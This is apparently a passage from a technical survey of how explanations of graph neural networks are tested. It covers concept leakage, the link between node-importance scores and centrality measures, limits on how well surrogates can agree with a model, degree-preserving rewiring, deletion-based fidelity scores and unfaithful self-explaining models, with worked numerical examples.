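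Two papers provide tests of this kind. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) predicts the class from the least relevant concepts, once with their true values and once with their predicted values. If the predicted values do better, they contain leaked information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains the model with concept labels shuffled among the examples. The shuffled labels contain no information about the class, so a model that still predicts the class well must be using information that the labels don't supply. The paper found strong leakage in a model whose final layer takes continuous concept scores as input.

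### Readable patterns, opaque combination

Jeon and Park make the opposite choice in GDLNN, where the inputs are exact and the final step is a neural network. Each input is 1 if the graph contains a certain pattern and 0 if it does not, which rules out leakage in the inputs. A pattern can put conditions on features, such as "a node with a value between 3 and 4, linked to a node with the value 2". In their version of the BA-2Motif dataset, the feature is the degree, so these are conditions on degree.

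To find a pattern, the method starts with a full description of one training graph. It then removes nodes and links or widens the ranges, as long as this does not lower a score that is higher for patterns found mainly in one class. The best patterns become the inputs of an ordinary neural network.

Nobody can read that network directly, so Jeon and Park explain its predictions with LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around a single prediction. LIME selected between 5 and 1,000 patterns. Jeon and Park also tested PL4XGL, an earlier method that needs no surrogate because it classifies each graph by its single best pattern.

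| Dataset | GIN | PL4XGL, one pattern | GDLNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 81.0% | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| NCI1 | 81.3% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| BBBP | 82.9% | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| ENZYMES | 64.3% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| PROTEINS | 71.3% | 62.1% | 68.1% |

GDLNN is more accurate than PL4XGL on all five datasets, by almost 11 points on NCI1 and 18 on ENZYMES. Unlike PL4XGL's exact explanations, however, GDLNN's are approximations and need to be tested like any other surrogate.

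### Causal effects and the number of terms

Even when contributions add up exactly to a model's score, they do not predict how the score would change if the graph changed. Suppose an additive model gives a graph 2 points for each triangle and 1 point for each open chain of three nodes. The five-node example graph has one triangle and three open chains, so its score is 5, of which the triangle contributes 2. Removing the link between a and b destroys the triangle but turns a, c and b into a fourth open chain. The score therefore falls by 1 point, to 4, rather than by 2. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that AMIGA's contributions do not estimate the effect of deleting a motif, and they suggest testing such effects by changing the graphs. A claim about real molecules would also require evidence that chemistry behaves as the model does.

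Exact explanations can still be long. For PROTEINS, with two features and 21 motifs, AMIGA has 46 curves. GNAN's model of PubMed has 1,500 curves, one for each combination of 500 words and three classes. With two classes, the concept bottleneck has up to 512 weights in its final layer. Explaining a single prediction can also take many numbers. An average molecule in Mutagenicity has 30 atoms, so AMIGA's three channels give 90 contributions. The molecule with bromine was easy to explain because three atoms accounted for most of its score.

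## Whether node-importance scores follow centrality

AMIGA's own formula gives the contributions of single atoms. An ordinary GNN has no such formula, so researchers use an attribution method to score each node's importance to a prediction. They may then correlate these scores with a centrality measure and summarize the result as, for example, "the model relies on hubs", meaning nodes with unusually many links. However, the correlation can also come from the architecture, the attribution method or the data.

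The simplest attribution method, saliency, uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a node's feature. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input, usually all zeros, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) distinguishes these gradient-based methods from decomposition-based ones, which divide the output among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, passes the output back through the model one layer at a time and keeps the total constant. Class activation mapping (CAM) works for models that add up the final node vectors, and scores each node by its term in that sum.

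### A correlation built into message passing

Consider a linear model with one feature per node. It sums over neighbours for $L$ rounds, multiplies by a learned number in each round, and adds up the final values. If $w$ is the product of the learned numbers, the output and its gradient are

$$f(x)=w\,\mathbf 1^\top A^Lx,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}=w\,(A^L\mathbf 1)_u.$$

The gradient for node $u$ is $w$ times the number of walks of length $L$ that start at $u$, because each walk carries the node's feature to the output once. With two rounds, the scores on the five-node example graph are 5, 5, 6, 4 and 2, times $w$. They correlate at 0.99 with Katz centrality and 0.93 with degree.

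Training can change only $w$, which scales all the scores equally. Apart from its sign, the correlation is therefore the same before training, after training, and after training on random labels. CAM gives the same scores here if every node starts with the value 1.

Many models also keep part of the node's own value in each round. If the weights are $a$ for the node itself and $b$ for the neighbours, the walk counts become

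$$(aI+bA)^L\mathbf 1=\sum_{k=0}^{L}\binom{L}{k}a^{L-k}b^k\,A^k\mathbf 1,$$

a mixture of walk lengths, as in Katz centrality. *EdgeNets* (2020) calls the unweighted sum of walk counts diffusion centrality and notes that it correlates with both Katz and eigenvector centrality.

Averaging over neighbours does not remove the effect. After two rounds of averaging, the gradients for a to e are 0.92, 0.92, 1.50, 1.00 and 0.67, and with more rounds they approach half the degree. This happens even though a model that averages cannot compute degree when all nodes have the same features. The gradients are correct, since changing the feature of c does affect the output most. But they measure how far a node's feature spreads, so saying that the model relies on hubs would wrongly suggest that it had learned to prefer them.

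*Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar result for untrained graph convolutional networks with a nonlinear step in each round. It adds up walks between nodes and concludes that a node's influence grows with the square root of its degree. The proof treats each node's neighbours as a random sample, so the result is a general tendency, and individual nodes can deviate from it. In the paper's tests on four real graphs, influence also rose with degree. Training a nonlinear model can strengthen or weaken this tendency, so any correlation between importance scores and degree has to be compared with the correlation the untrained model would give.

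### Katz centrality and the Fiedler vector

Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Explanations of Deep Graph Networks Through Node Centrality and Connectivity*, used such correlations to compare two kinds of GNN. Convolutional models run a fixed number of rounds, each with its own learned weights. Recursive models repeat one round until the node vectors stop changing. For each kind, they compared node-importance scores with Katz centrality and with the Fiedler vector.

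The Fiedler vector is the eigenvector of $D-A$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue, which is called the algebraic connectivity. Its signs divide a graph into two parts with few links between them. On the example graph, its entries are 0.42, 0.42, 0.20, −0.34 and −0.70, which separates the triangle from the tail. Reversing all the signs gives an equally valid Fiedler vector, so one has to fix the sign in each graph before averaging correlations.

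The recursive models' scores aligned better with Katz centrality, while the convolutional models' scores aligned better with the Fiedler vector. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that recursive models tend to recognise low-order structure, such as well-connected nodes, while convolutional models tend to recognise high-order structure, such as whole motifs.

Neither the correlation with the Fiedler vector nor the correlation with Katz centrality is informative alone. On the example graph, scores of 1 for the triangle and 0 for the tail have a correlation of 0.95 with the Fiedler vector and 0.78 with Katz centrality. If only node c, the one node of degree 3, has a score of 1, the correlations are 0.23 and 0.70. The triangle scores match Katz centrality better than the degree-based scores do, and only the correlation with the Fiedler vector distinguishes the two sets of scores.

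The recursive model in this research is a graph echo state network, and its match with Katz centrality follows almost directly from its design. With one number per node, the same feature everywhere and no nonlinear step, each round computes

$$h=\omega\mathbf 1+\theta Ah,$$

and the values settle at

$$h=\omega\Big(\mathbf 1+\sum_{k\ge1}\theta^kA^k\mathbf 1\Big).$$

The sum is Katz centrality with $\eta=1/\theta$. *Community Detection via Katz and Eigenvector Centrality* (2019) describes Katz centrality as eigenvector centrality with a "free" amount given to every node, which here is $\omega$. The message-passing weights of a graph echo state network are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer, so the resemblance to Katz centrality exists before the model is trained on any labels. The resemblance is therefore useful for studying architectures, but it is not evidence of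 what the model learned from the data.

In a companion paper, *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda give figures for three artificial datasets, BA2Motif, Grid-House and BA2grid. In BA2grid, half of the 2,000 graphs contain a three-by-three grid and the others contain no added pattern. They point out that average degree alone separates the classes in all three datasets, so they measured how well CAM scores identified the motif nodes and, separately, all nodes of degree 3 or more. The table gives average AUCs on BA2Motif for models with over 90% accuracy.

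| Model | Rounds | Motif nodes | Nodes of degree 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 2 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| GIN | 5 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| GraphConv | 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GraphConv | 2 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| GraphConv | 5 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| PNA | 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| PNA | 5 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Graph echo state network | Up to 50 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

If all nodes start with the same feature, one round of message passing yields only the degree, so degree alone achieves an AUC of 0.78 for the motif. PNA never exceeds this. It is a convolutional model, but its aggregation step explicitly includes the degree and its scores resemble those of the recursive model, so the difference is not simply between convolutional and recursive designs. The deeper GIN and GraphConv models do pick out the motif, but because of the 1-WL limit they can distinguish its nodes only by the degrees around them.

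Training can also affect which nodes score highly. Some two-round GINs trained on BA2Motif favoured the motif and others favoured high-degree nodes, and the preference varied with the overall size of the learned weights. *Bridging XAI and Spectral Analysis to Investigate the Inductive Biases* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, analyses how abruptly importance scores change between linked nodes. Katz centrality is at the abrupt end of this scale and the Fiedler vector is at the smooth end. On real chemical data, the models' scores fell at various points in between.

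### Hubs in breast cancer data

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, May 2026) compares four attribution methods on a GNN that distinguishes breast cancer from normal tissue. The data covered 1,109 cancer samples and 113 normal ones. Nodes represent genes and the proteins they encode, each node's feature is the gene's activity, and the edges are 100,000 well-supported protein interactions. The model sums over neighbours for three rounds and reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7%.

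The study gives each gene a hub score based on the importance of the genes around it:

$$\text{hub score}=\frac{\text{mean importance at distance 1}+\text{mean importance at distance 2}}{2\times\text{mean importance at distance 3 or more}}.$$

The gene's own importance does not appear in this formula. A high value means that importance is concentrated near the gene.

Higgins and colleagues also combined percentile ranks from integrated gradients, saliency and LRP into a consensus, and tuned the consensus weights in a second version. They compared the hub scores with degree by rank correlation and by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of degree. The middle column below is the squared rank correlation.

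| Hub score | Rank correlation with degree | Variance in ranks explained by degree | Variance in scores explained by log-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 52% | 19.6% |
| Consensus | 0.69 | 48% | 2.3% |
| Tuned consensus | 0.79 | 62% | 2.3% |

Both kinds of result can hold because rank correlation depends only on the order of the genes, while the straight-line fit depends on the size of each score. For example, 100 genes could have evenly spaced log-degrees and, from lowest degree to highest, hub scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, then one million for the last. The rank correlation would be 1, but log-degree would explain only 3% of the variance in the scores, because nearly all the variance comes from the last gene.

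The real consensus scores are similarly uneven. The cancer gene TP53 ranks fifth with a score of 983, while ESR1 ranks 70th with 59. Percentile ranks cannot exceed 100%, so a ratio of 983 requires the distant genes to have an average percentile of about 0.1% or less. TP53's score is so high largely because this denominator is tiny. A tiny denominator is more likely for a hub, because most other genes lie within two links of it and only a few poorly connected ones remain in the distant group.

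Higgins and colleagues conclude that the consensus greatly reduces the dependence on degree, because the explained variance falls from 19.6% to 2.3%. The rank correlations contradict this, since the tuned consensus follows degree more closely than integrated gradients does, and ranks are what matter for choosing which genes to study. They also subtracted the fitted line to remove the effect of degree, then ranked the genes again. TP53 stayed fifth, while MYC fell from 151st to 869th in the untuned consensus. But subtracting a line that explains 2.3% of the variance removes little of the dependence on degree, so TP53's stable rank is weak evidence that its importance doesn't depend on degree. Fitting the logarithm of the hub score, or its rank, would be a stronger test.

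In a linear fit, log-degree explained less than 0.1% of the variance in hub scores for LRP and saliency, though this does not rule out a strong relation between the ranks. For GNNExplainer, log-degree explained 8.5% of the variance, and genes with more links tended to have lower hub scores.

The methods also gave different scores to four known cancer genes and their neighbours. Average importance among each gene and its neighbours was 4.4 to 11.2 times the average elsewhere with integrated gradients, 2.0 to 2.8 times with saliency, and 0.1 to 0.3 times with GNNExplainer. Although all three methods explained the same model, one could conclude from integrated gradients that the model relies on these hubs and from GNNExplainer that it largely ignores them.

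Integrated gradients gave all four genes a score of 0, with high scores among their neighbours. Higgins and colleagues interpret this "eye-of-the-storm" pattern as a sign that the relevant signal lies around a hub instead of in it. A simpler explanation could be that these genes had input values of zero, perhaps because their measurements were missing. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input, so a zero input would produce a score of 0 even for TP53 and ESR1, whose saliency was clearly above zero.

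### GNNExplainer and random seeds

A centrality summary is also unreliable if the importance scores change from one run to the next. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) tested GNNExplainer's scores for node features. They trained GCNs, GATs and GINs to distinguish Erdős–Rényi graphs from Barabási–Albert graphs, each with 300 nodes and about three links per node. The features were degree, clustering coefficient, average neighbour degree and core number. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ links.

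All the models reached 100% accuracy, but the importance of the features changed with the architecture, the number of rounds, the length of the node vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient's score was stable, and it was always low. The scores were also unstable when the models had to separate randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and the US airport network.

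Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to matter most, because the two kinds of random graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed. GNNExplainer often ranked degree below core number and neighbour degree, which they count against it. But the models average over all nodes, and the average degree is about 6 in both classes. Core number distinguishes the classes much more easily. When each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph brings three links, practically every node has core number 3, while core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph of this size. A model that relied on core number could be perfectly accurate, and an explanation that ranked core number first would then be faithful.

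The same reasoning applies to the result for random seeds, because changing the seed produced a new model, which may have learned to use a different feature. Measuring the instability of GNNExplainer itself requires running it several times on one fixed model. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda report in *Exposing Inductive Biases of Deep Graph Networks through Explainable AI* that they chose CAM because it gave more stable node scores than either GNNExplainer or integrated gradients.

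Random variation in node-importance scores limits how strongly they can correlate with centrality. If the scores from two runs on the same model have a correlation of $r$, and the runs differ only by independent noise, a fixed statistic such as degree can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt r$ with either run. At $r=0.5$ the limit is 0.71, even if the noise-free scores would correlate perfectly with degree. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the scores are noisy.

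### Centrality inside the attribution method

Some attribution methods use centrality in their own calculations. EiX-GNN, first released in 2022, samples subgraphs of the input, which it calls concepts, and connects them in a new graph. The weight between concepts $i$ and $j$ is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{d_i}{d_j}\,s_{ij},$$

where $d$ is the density of a concept and $s_{ij}$ measures how differently the model responds to the two. Raison, Bourdon and Helbert (2023), in *EiX-GNN*, then rank the concepts by PageRank, a form of eigenvector centrality. A high rank shows that a concept is central among the sampled concepts, whatever the centrality of its nodes in the original graph.

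EiX-GNN uses density because dense subgraphs collect more information from neighbours. But PageRank requires dividing each row of weights by its total, which cancels $d_i$ and leaves $d_j$ in the denominator, so the formula as written favours sparse concepts. Comparing EiX-GNN's results with subgraph density would therefore partly measure this formula rather than the model.

### Controls for a claim about hubs

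As with probes, the first control is to repeat the measurement on untrained copies of the model. Retraining with several seeds then shows whether a learned bias toward hubs recurs across models.

Using several attribution methods guards against the quirks of any single method. *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that gradient-based methods sometimes give high scores to features with little real influence. Agreement between saliency and integrated gradients provides only limited support, because both use gradients and can reflect the same correlation built into message passing.

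The remaining control is to compare nodes of equal degree. On the example graph, the two-round scores of 5, 5, 6, 4 and 2 have a correlation of 0.44 with betweenness, but this comes from c and e, the nodes with the most and the fewest links. Among a, b and d, which all have degree 2, d has the highest betweenness but the lowest score, so the correlation does not show that the model favours nodes with high betweenness.

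Higgins and colleagues call for such degree-matched controls before anyone draws conclusions about disease mechanisms. For their data, this would mean comparing known cancer genes with other genes of similar degree. TP53 has 2,055 neighbours in the interaction database, so it may have few close matches. The comparison would then have to include genes with somewhat different degrees, and those differences could still affect the scores.

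## Testing faithfulness and what simplicity costs

Suppose that 100 graphs have the same mean degree and the same number of triangles, and that a model assigns 70 of them to class A and 30 to class B. A surrogate that receives only these two statistics has to give the same answer for all 100 graphs. Its best answer is A, which agrees with the model on 70 of them. A larger decision tree or a neural network would do no better. The choice of statistics therefore limits how often any surrogate that uses them can agree with the model.

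### The ceiling on agreement

In a larger collection, each combination of values $s$ has its own largest class share, and the ceiling is the average of these shares over the graphs:

$$\text{ceiling}=\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_y P\big(f(G)=y\mid s(G)=s\big)\Big].$$

If the collection contains another 100 graphs that share a different combination and the model puts 96 of them in one class, the ceiling is 166 out of 200, or 83%.

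For a numeric output such as a probability, the best guess for each combination is the model's average output there, $\mathbb E[f\mid s]$. The variance of the output splits into two parts,

$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[f\mid s]\big)+\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid s)\big],$$

and the last term is the variation among graphs with identical statistics, which no function of $s$ can reproduce. The highest possible $R^2$ is therefore

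$$R^2_{\max}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb E[f\mid s])}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

In the five-node example graph, the two-round sum gives 5, 5 and 4 to the three nodes of degree 2. Any function of degree must give all three the same value. The best choice is their mean, 4.67, which limits R² to 0.93. The straight line fitted to the same outputs reached 0.87. About 0.07 of the 0.13 shortfall comes from using degree alone, and about 0.06 from using a straight line.

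Estimating the ceiling from real data is harder, because few graphs share exactly the same values. If the graphs come in matching pairs and the model's answers within each pair are coin flips, half the pairs will agree by chance, so the average largest share is 75%, although the true ceiling is 50%. If every graph has its own combination of values, the estimate is 100% whatever the true ceiling is. A safer approach is to fit a large surrogate, too complex to read, to the same statistics and test it on new graphs. If it agrees with the model on 92% of them and a tree with three questions agrees on 85%, the tree's simplicity lowers agreement by at least 7 points, and the missing statistics lower it by at most 8.

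A high ceiling is not evidence that the model uses the statistics. On BA-2Motifs, the number of links and the number of triangles both have a ceiling of 100%.

### Agreement against length

Adding a statistic divides the groups more finely, so it can never lower the ceiling on agreement. Suppose the model puts 70 of the 100 graphs with equal statistics in A and 30 in B. Of these graphs, 60 have a long diameter, with 55 in A and 5 in B. The other 40 are split into 15 in A and 25 in B. A surrogate that also receives the diameter can agree with the model on 55 + 25 = 80 graphs instead of 70. But a new statistic may not raise the ceiling. If it had split the graphs into one half with 45 in A and 5 in B and another with 25 in each, the ceiling would have stayed at 70, even though the two halves clearly differ.

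Each added term also makes the explanation longer. In this invented example, each # stands for two percentage points above 50%:

```
Terms   Agreement with the model on new graphs
  0     60%  #####
  1     74%  ############
  2     82%  ################
  3     88%  ###################
  5     90%  ####################
 10     92%  #####################
 20     92%  #####################
```

With no terms, the surrogate always gives the more common answer. The first three terms raise its agreement with the network by 28 percentage points, and the next seven add 4. Most readers would probably be better served by three terms and a note that the rule fails on 12% of graphs. The comparison has to use new graphs, because agreement on the graphs used for fitting tends to keep rising as the surrogate memorises them. An explanation can also have many terms but use only one statistic. A tree with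 20 thresholds on degree is an example, and like a tree with two, it is limited by how well degree alone can predict the network's answers.

How long an explanation must be to reach a given level of agreement with the model depends on the language of the explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* compares a model that checks whether a graph has any link with one that checks whether every node has a link. For any graph that both accept, the smallest subgraph that still gets a "yes" is a single link, so highlighting it does not distinguish the two models. The subgraphs that would be more informative are large. For the first model, the most faithful subgraph is the whole graph, and for the second, the subgraph must include enough links to touch all the nodes. Graph statistics give short and clearly different explanations, "the number of links is above 0" for the first model and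 "the minimum degree is at least 1" for the second.

The paper also tested this on graphs of red and blue nodes, where the task is to say which colour is more common. It added a simple linear rule on colour counts to two models that highlight subgraphs, and both learned to use only the rule. On test graphs unlike those in training, the versions with the rule were 99% to 100% accurate, while GIN scored 94% and 87%.

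### Changing a statistic without changing the others

Agreement shows that an explanation predicts the model's output. The usual next step is to change the supposed cause and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This is difficult with graph statistics because changing the links to alter one statistic usually alters others.

Adding a link between a and d in the example graph, for instance, also changes some of node c's statistics. Its degree stays at 3 and its closeness at 0.80. But its betweenness falls from 4 to 1, because the shortest paths from a to d and e no longer pass through c, and those from b to d and e now have an equally short alternative through a. Its clustering coefficient rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

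At the same time, the two-round sum for c rises from 6 to 8 because its neighbours a and d each gained a link. Someone tracking betweenness might wrongly conclude from the higher output that the model penalises it.

### Rewiring with fixed degrees

One can at least hold some statistics still while the rest change. Degree-preserving rewiring picks two links, u-v and x-y, and replaces them with u-y and x-v, provided that neither exists already and all four nodes are different. Every node loses one link and gains one. In the example, replacing a-c and d-e with a-d and c-e turns the triangle with a tail into a square with one extra node:

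| | a | b | c | d | e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, before and after | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Two-round sum before | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Two-round sum after | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 22 |

Four of the five node outputs change even though every degree stays the same, so a node's degree alone does not explain its output. No such swap can change the total of the outputs, because a node of degree $k$ passes the number $k$ to each of its $k$ neighbours, so the total is always the sum of the squared degrees. If this model predicted a property of the whole graph from the total, degrees would explain the prediction completely.

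If the output changes when a graph is rewired with every node's degree kept the same, the model can't be computing a function of degree alone, however complicated. An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because a model that gave every graph the same answer would also pass. One therefore has to change the degrees as well and check that the output changes. Rewiring a graph many times also gives an estimate of the variance that degree leaves unexplained, but the estimate applies to random graphs with those degrees, not to the graphs in the data.

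Stricter swaps, like those Stamm and colleagues used to study PageRank, can narrow down what else matters. They preserve each node's 1-WL colour for a chosen number of rounds, and after two rounds the colour records a node's degree and its neighbours' degrees. If a model's node outputs change under ordinary rewiring but hardly change when the swaps preserve two rounds of colours, the neighbours' degrees account for most of the difference. If nodes have features, the swaps should exchange only neighbours with the same features. Otherwise an atom might get an oxygen neighbour in place of a carbon, which could itself change the output.

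### Graphs that never occur

Rewiring a molecule can produce a structure that no chemist could make. The training data contained nothing like it, so the model's prediction may reveal little about how it handles real molecules. To test a claim such as "the model recognises toxic drugs by their rings", one can instead compare the model's predictions on pairs of real molecules that have the same node degrees but different numbers of rings.

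Artificial graphs are a fair test of claims about what a model computes. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) used them to check its own explanations. It generates typical graphs for each of a model's classes, and for some classes these did not match the pattern that defined the class. This suggested that the model was relying on only part of the pattern. *GNNInterpreter* then tested the model on graphs that contained misleading partial patterns but not the real one, and the model misclassified a large portion of them. The explanation had predicted errors on graphs the model had never seen, which is stronger evidence than agreement on ordinary test data.

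### Deletion scores

For highlighted subgraphs, the standard tests delete part of the graph. Let $p(G)$ be the model's probability for the class it predicts, and let $R$ be the highlighted part. Then

$$\text{Fidelity}_+=p(G)-p(G\setminus R),\qquad \text{Fidelity}_-=p(G)-p(R),$$

averaged over the test graphs. Fidelity+ measures necessity and should be high, because removing what the model relies on should lower its confidence. Fidelity− measures sufficiency and should be low, because the highlighted part should be enough by itself. If a model's probability is 0.90 on the full graph, 0.30 without the highlighted part and 0.85 on the highlighted part alone, Fidelity+ is 0.60 and Fidelity− is 0.05. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) proposes measuring both properties as probabilities, because most real datasets have no known correct explanation to compare with.

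Deleting almost anything can change a prediction, so these scores need a baseline. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, which is 0.74 in the example, and subtracts the score for the same number of randomly chosen links. Random links are a weak baseline for a claim about a graph statistic. A better test of whether a model uses triangles is to compare deleting a link that belongs to a triangle with deleting one that doesn't, where the endpoints of the two links have matching degrees. Both deletions then change the degrees and the number of links equally.

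Deleting a link can mean removing it from the graph or only silencing the message it carries. Suppose a model averages the values of a node's three neighbours, which are 2, 4 and 9, to get 5. Removing the link to the 9 and averaging the remaining two values gives 3, while silencing its message but still dividing by three gives 2. If the model sums the values instead, both methods give 6. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, measured how much this difference matters on nine datasets, training 40 models for each combination of dataset and design. They ranked the links by importance under each meaning of deletion, then scored both rankings under both meanings.

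For GIN, which sums neighbor features, the two meanings gave the same results up to rounding error, as already proved. For the GCN and an attention model, 11 combinations were usable. In 10 of them, the comparison between the two rankings depended on which meaning the test used, and in 9, each ranking scored higher under the meaning used to build it. A good deletion score can therefore reflect a convention that the explanation method shares with the test.

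In a GCN, silencing a message leaves the degrees in the formula unchanged, while deleting the link lowers them and changes the weight of every remaining message. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that, in the first round of a model that adds up weighted messages, the difference between the two results comes entirely from these changed weights. Comparing the results could help explanations based on degree, because it would separate the effect of losing a neighbour from the effect of a lower degree.

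Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. A deletion score is hard to interpret unless the report states what was removed, how it was removed, and which output was measured.

### Models that explain themselves unfaithfully

Some GNNs produce a highlighted subgraph as part of every prediction. One component, the extractor, picks the subgraph, and another, the classifier, makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows why this design does not guarantee faithfulness, even though the classifier receives no other input.

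In their example, the label again depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means one class and green the other. The model then classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. They prove that five published designs can reach the best possible value of their training objective this way.

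They then trained three designs to give such explanations on purpose, using punctuation marks for sentences and background patches for images of digits. In most cases the models were about as accurate as normally trained ones. Since these explanations were known to be unfaithful, a good test should reject them. The table shows the share rejected for one design, GSAT:

| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | EST |
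|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12% | 15% | 49% |
| Digits | 65% | 38% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 21% | 5% | 94% |
| Sentences | 51% | 19% | 62% |

Fidelity− fails on the coloured nodes because keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie. The extractor picks green again and the prediction stays the same. Azzolin and colleagues propose a test, EST, that keeps the highlighted part and adds back various portions of the rest. It rejects the explanation if any of these graphs changes the prediction. A partial graph with more blue nodes than red would show that the green node is irrelevant.

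EST is strict and may reject a faithful explanation because one of the partial graphs is unnatural. But when GSAT was trained normally on the digits, it highlighted the digit itself, and EST rejected only 2% of its explanations.

The failure also occurred in normal training, without manipulation. Two designs were at least 98% accurate but highlighted green and violet nodes. Another model was 87% accurate on the digits but highlighted the background, and EST rejected over 99% of its explanations. On the sentences, GSAT highlighted everything, which is uninformative but cannot be rejected by any sufficiency test.

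Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, assessed readable designs more broadly, with ten measures, five models and six datasets. Two of the models compare parts of the input with small learned graphs, and a third compares them with learned prototypes. GIN, with importance scores from integrated gradients, served as the opaque reference. The first set of scores is the overlap between the highlighted nodes and the pattern that people regard as correct:

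| Model | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Attention network | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| ProtGNN (prototypes) | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| GKNN (learned graphs) | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| KerGNN (learned graphs) | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Only GKNN matched GIN on both datasets. These scores measure plausibility, but Proszewska and Siddharth also ran a test that is closer to measuring faithfulness. They randomly altered the learned graphs and prototypes, which are supposed to drive the predictions, and checked whether the explanations of single predictions changed. The explanations changed little, so they infer that the models may make little use of the learned graphs and prototypes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the explanations before and after the change would also overlap heavily if a lenient threshold highlighted most of the nodes.

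Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, reached a similar conclusion about ProtGNN and another prototype model, PGIB. They masked the prototypes that differed most between classes and subtracted Fidelity− from Fidelity+. With half the prototypes counted as important, the result on MUTAG was 0.5 percentage points for ProtGNN and −21.9 for PGIB. PGIB's negative result means that keeping only the important prototypes disturbed its predictions more than removing them did. Liu and colleagues designed the test for their own competing model, so it may have favoured that model.

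All these designs have an opaque part through which information can bypass the readable part. Additive models such as AMIGA, whose terms add up exactly to the score, have no opaque part.

### Whether readers can use the explanation

An explanation's legibility is as measurable as its agreement with the model, but researchers measure it much less often. Legibility has at least three parts: whether readers know the statistics used, can handle the number of terms, and can predict the model's output from the explanation.

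Anyone can count a node's links after one sentence of instruction. Betweenness takes longer to explain and is nearly impossible to work out by eye. In a molecule of 30 atoms, a reader would have to trace the shortest paths between 406 pairs of atoms to find the betweenness of one atom. Software can calculate the number, but the reader still has to know what it means. A short quiz could test this, for instance by asking which of two nodes in a small drawing has the higher betweenness.

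To support their limit on the number of terms, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues cite the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who put the capacity of short-term memory at about four items. That is a reasonable limit for a rule people apply in their heads, but they could manage more terms with the rule on paper.

The most direct measure is to show people the explanation, give them new graphs and ask what the model will answer. It can favour an explanation with lower agreement. Suppose a long rule agrees with a two-class model on 90% of graphs, but readers apply it correctly only 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the readers predict the model correctly on

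$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$$

of graphs. A shorter rule with 85% agreement that readers apply correctly 97% of the time gets them to 83%. A control group without the explanation is also necessary, because people can often guess the model's answer from their own knowledge of the subject.

The largest recent user study of GNN explanations addressed an easier question, which form of explanation people prefer. It appears in *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which explains node classification by choosing typical nodes for each class. A language model then writes a rule for the nodes around each typical node, using features, degree and the classes of neighbours. The rules matched the GNNs' predictions on 78% to 93% of test nodes across eight datasets. Sixty participants saw five explanations, each as a text and as a drawing of a subgraph, and preferred the text in 200 of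 300 cases.

| Question | Preferred text | Preferred drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 17 |
| 2 | 41 | 19 |
| 3 | 36 | 24 |
| 4 | 42 | 18 |
| 5 | 38 | 22 |

The preference for text was not statistically significant in question 3, where the drawing was deliberately small and simple. The test on all 300 answers treats them as independent, although each person gave five. Counting people instead of answers avoids this problem, and 45 of the 60 people chose text more often than drawings. The preference is therefore real, but nobody had to predict what a GNN would do, and readers can like a fluent sentence and still misunderstand the model.

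### Rudin's objection

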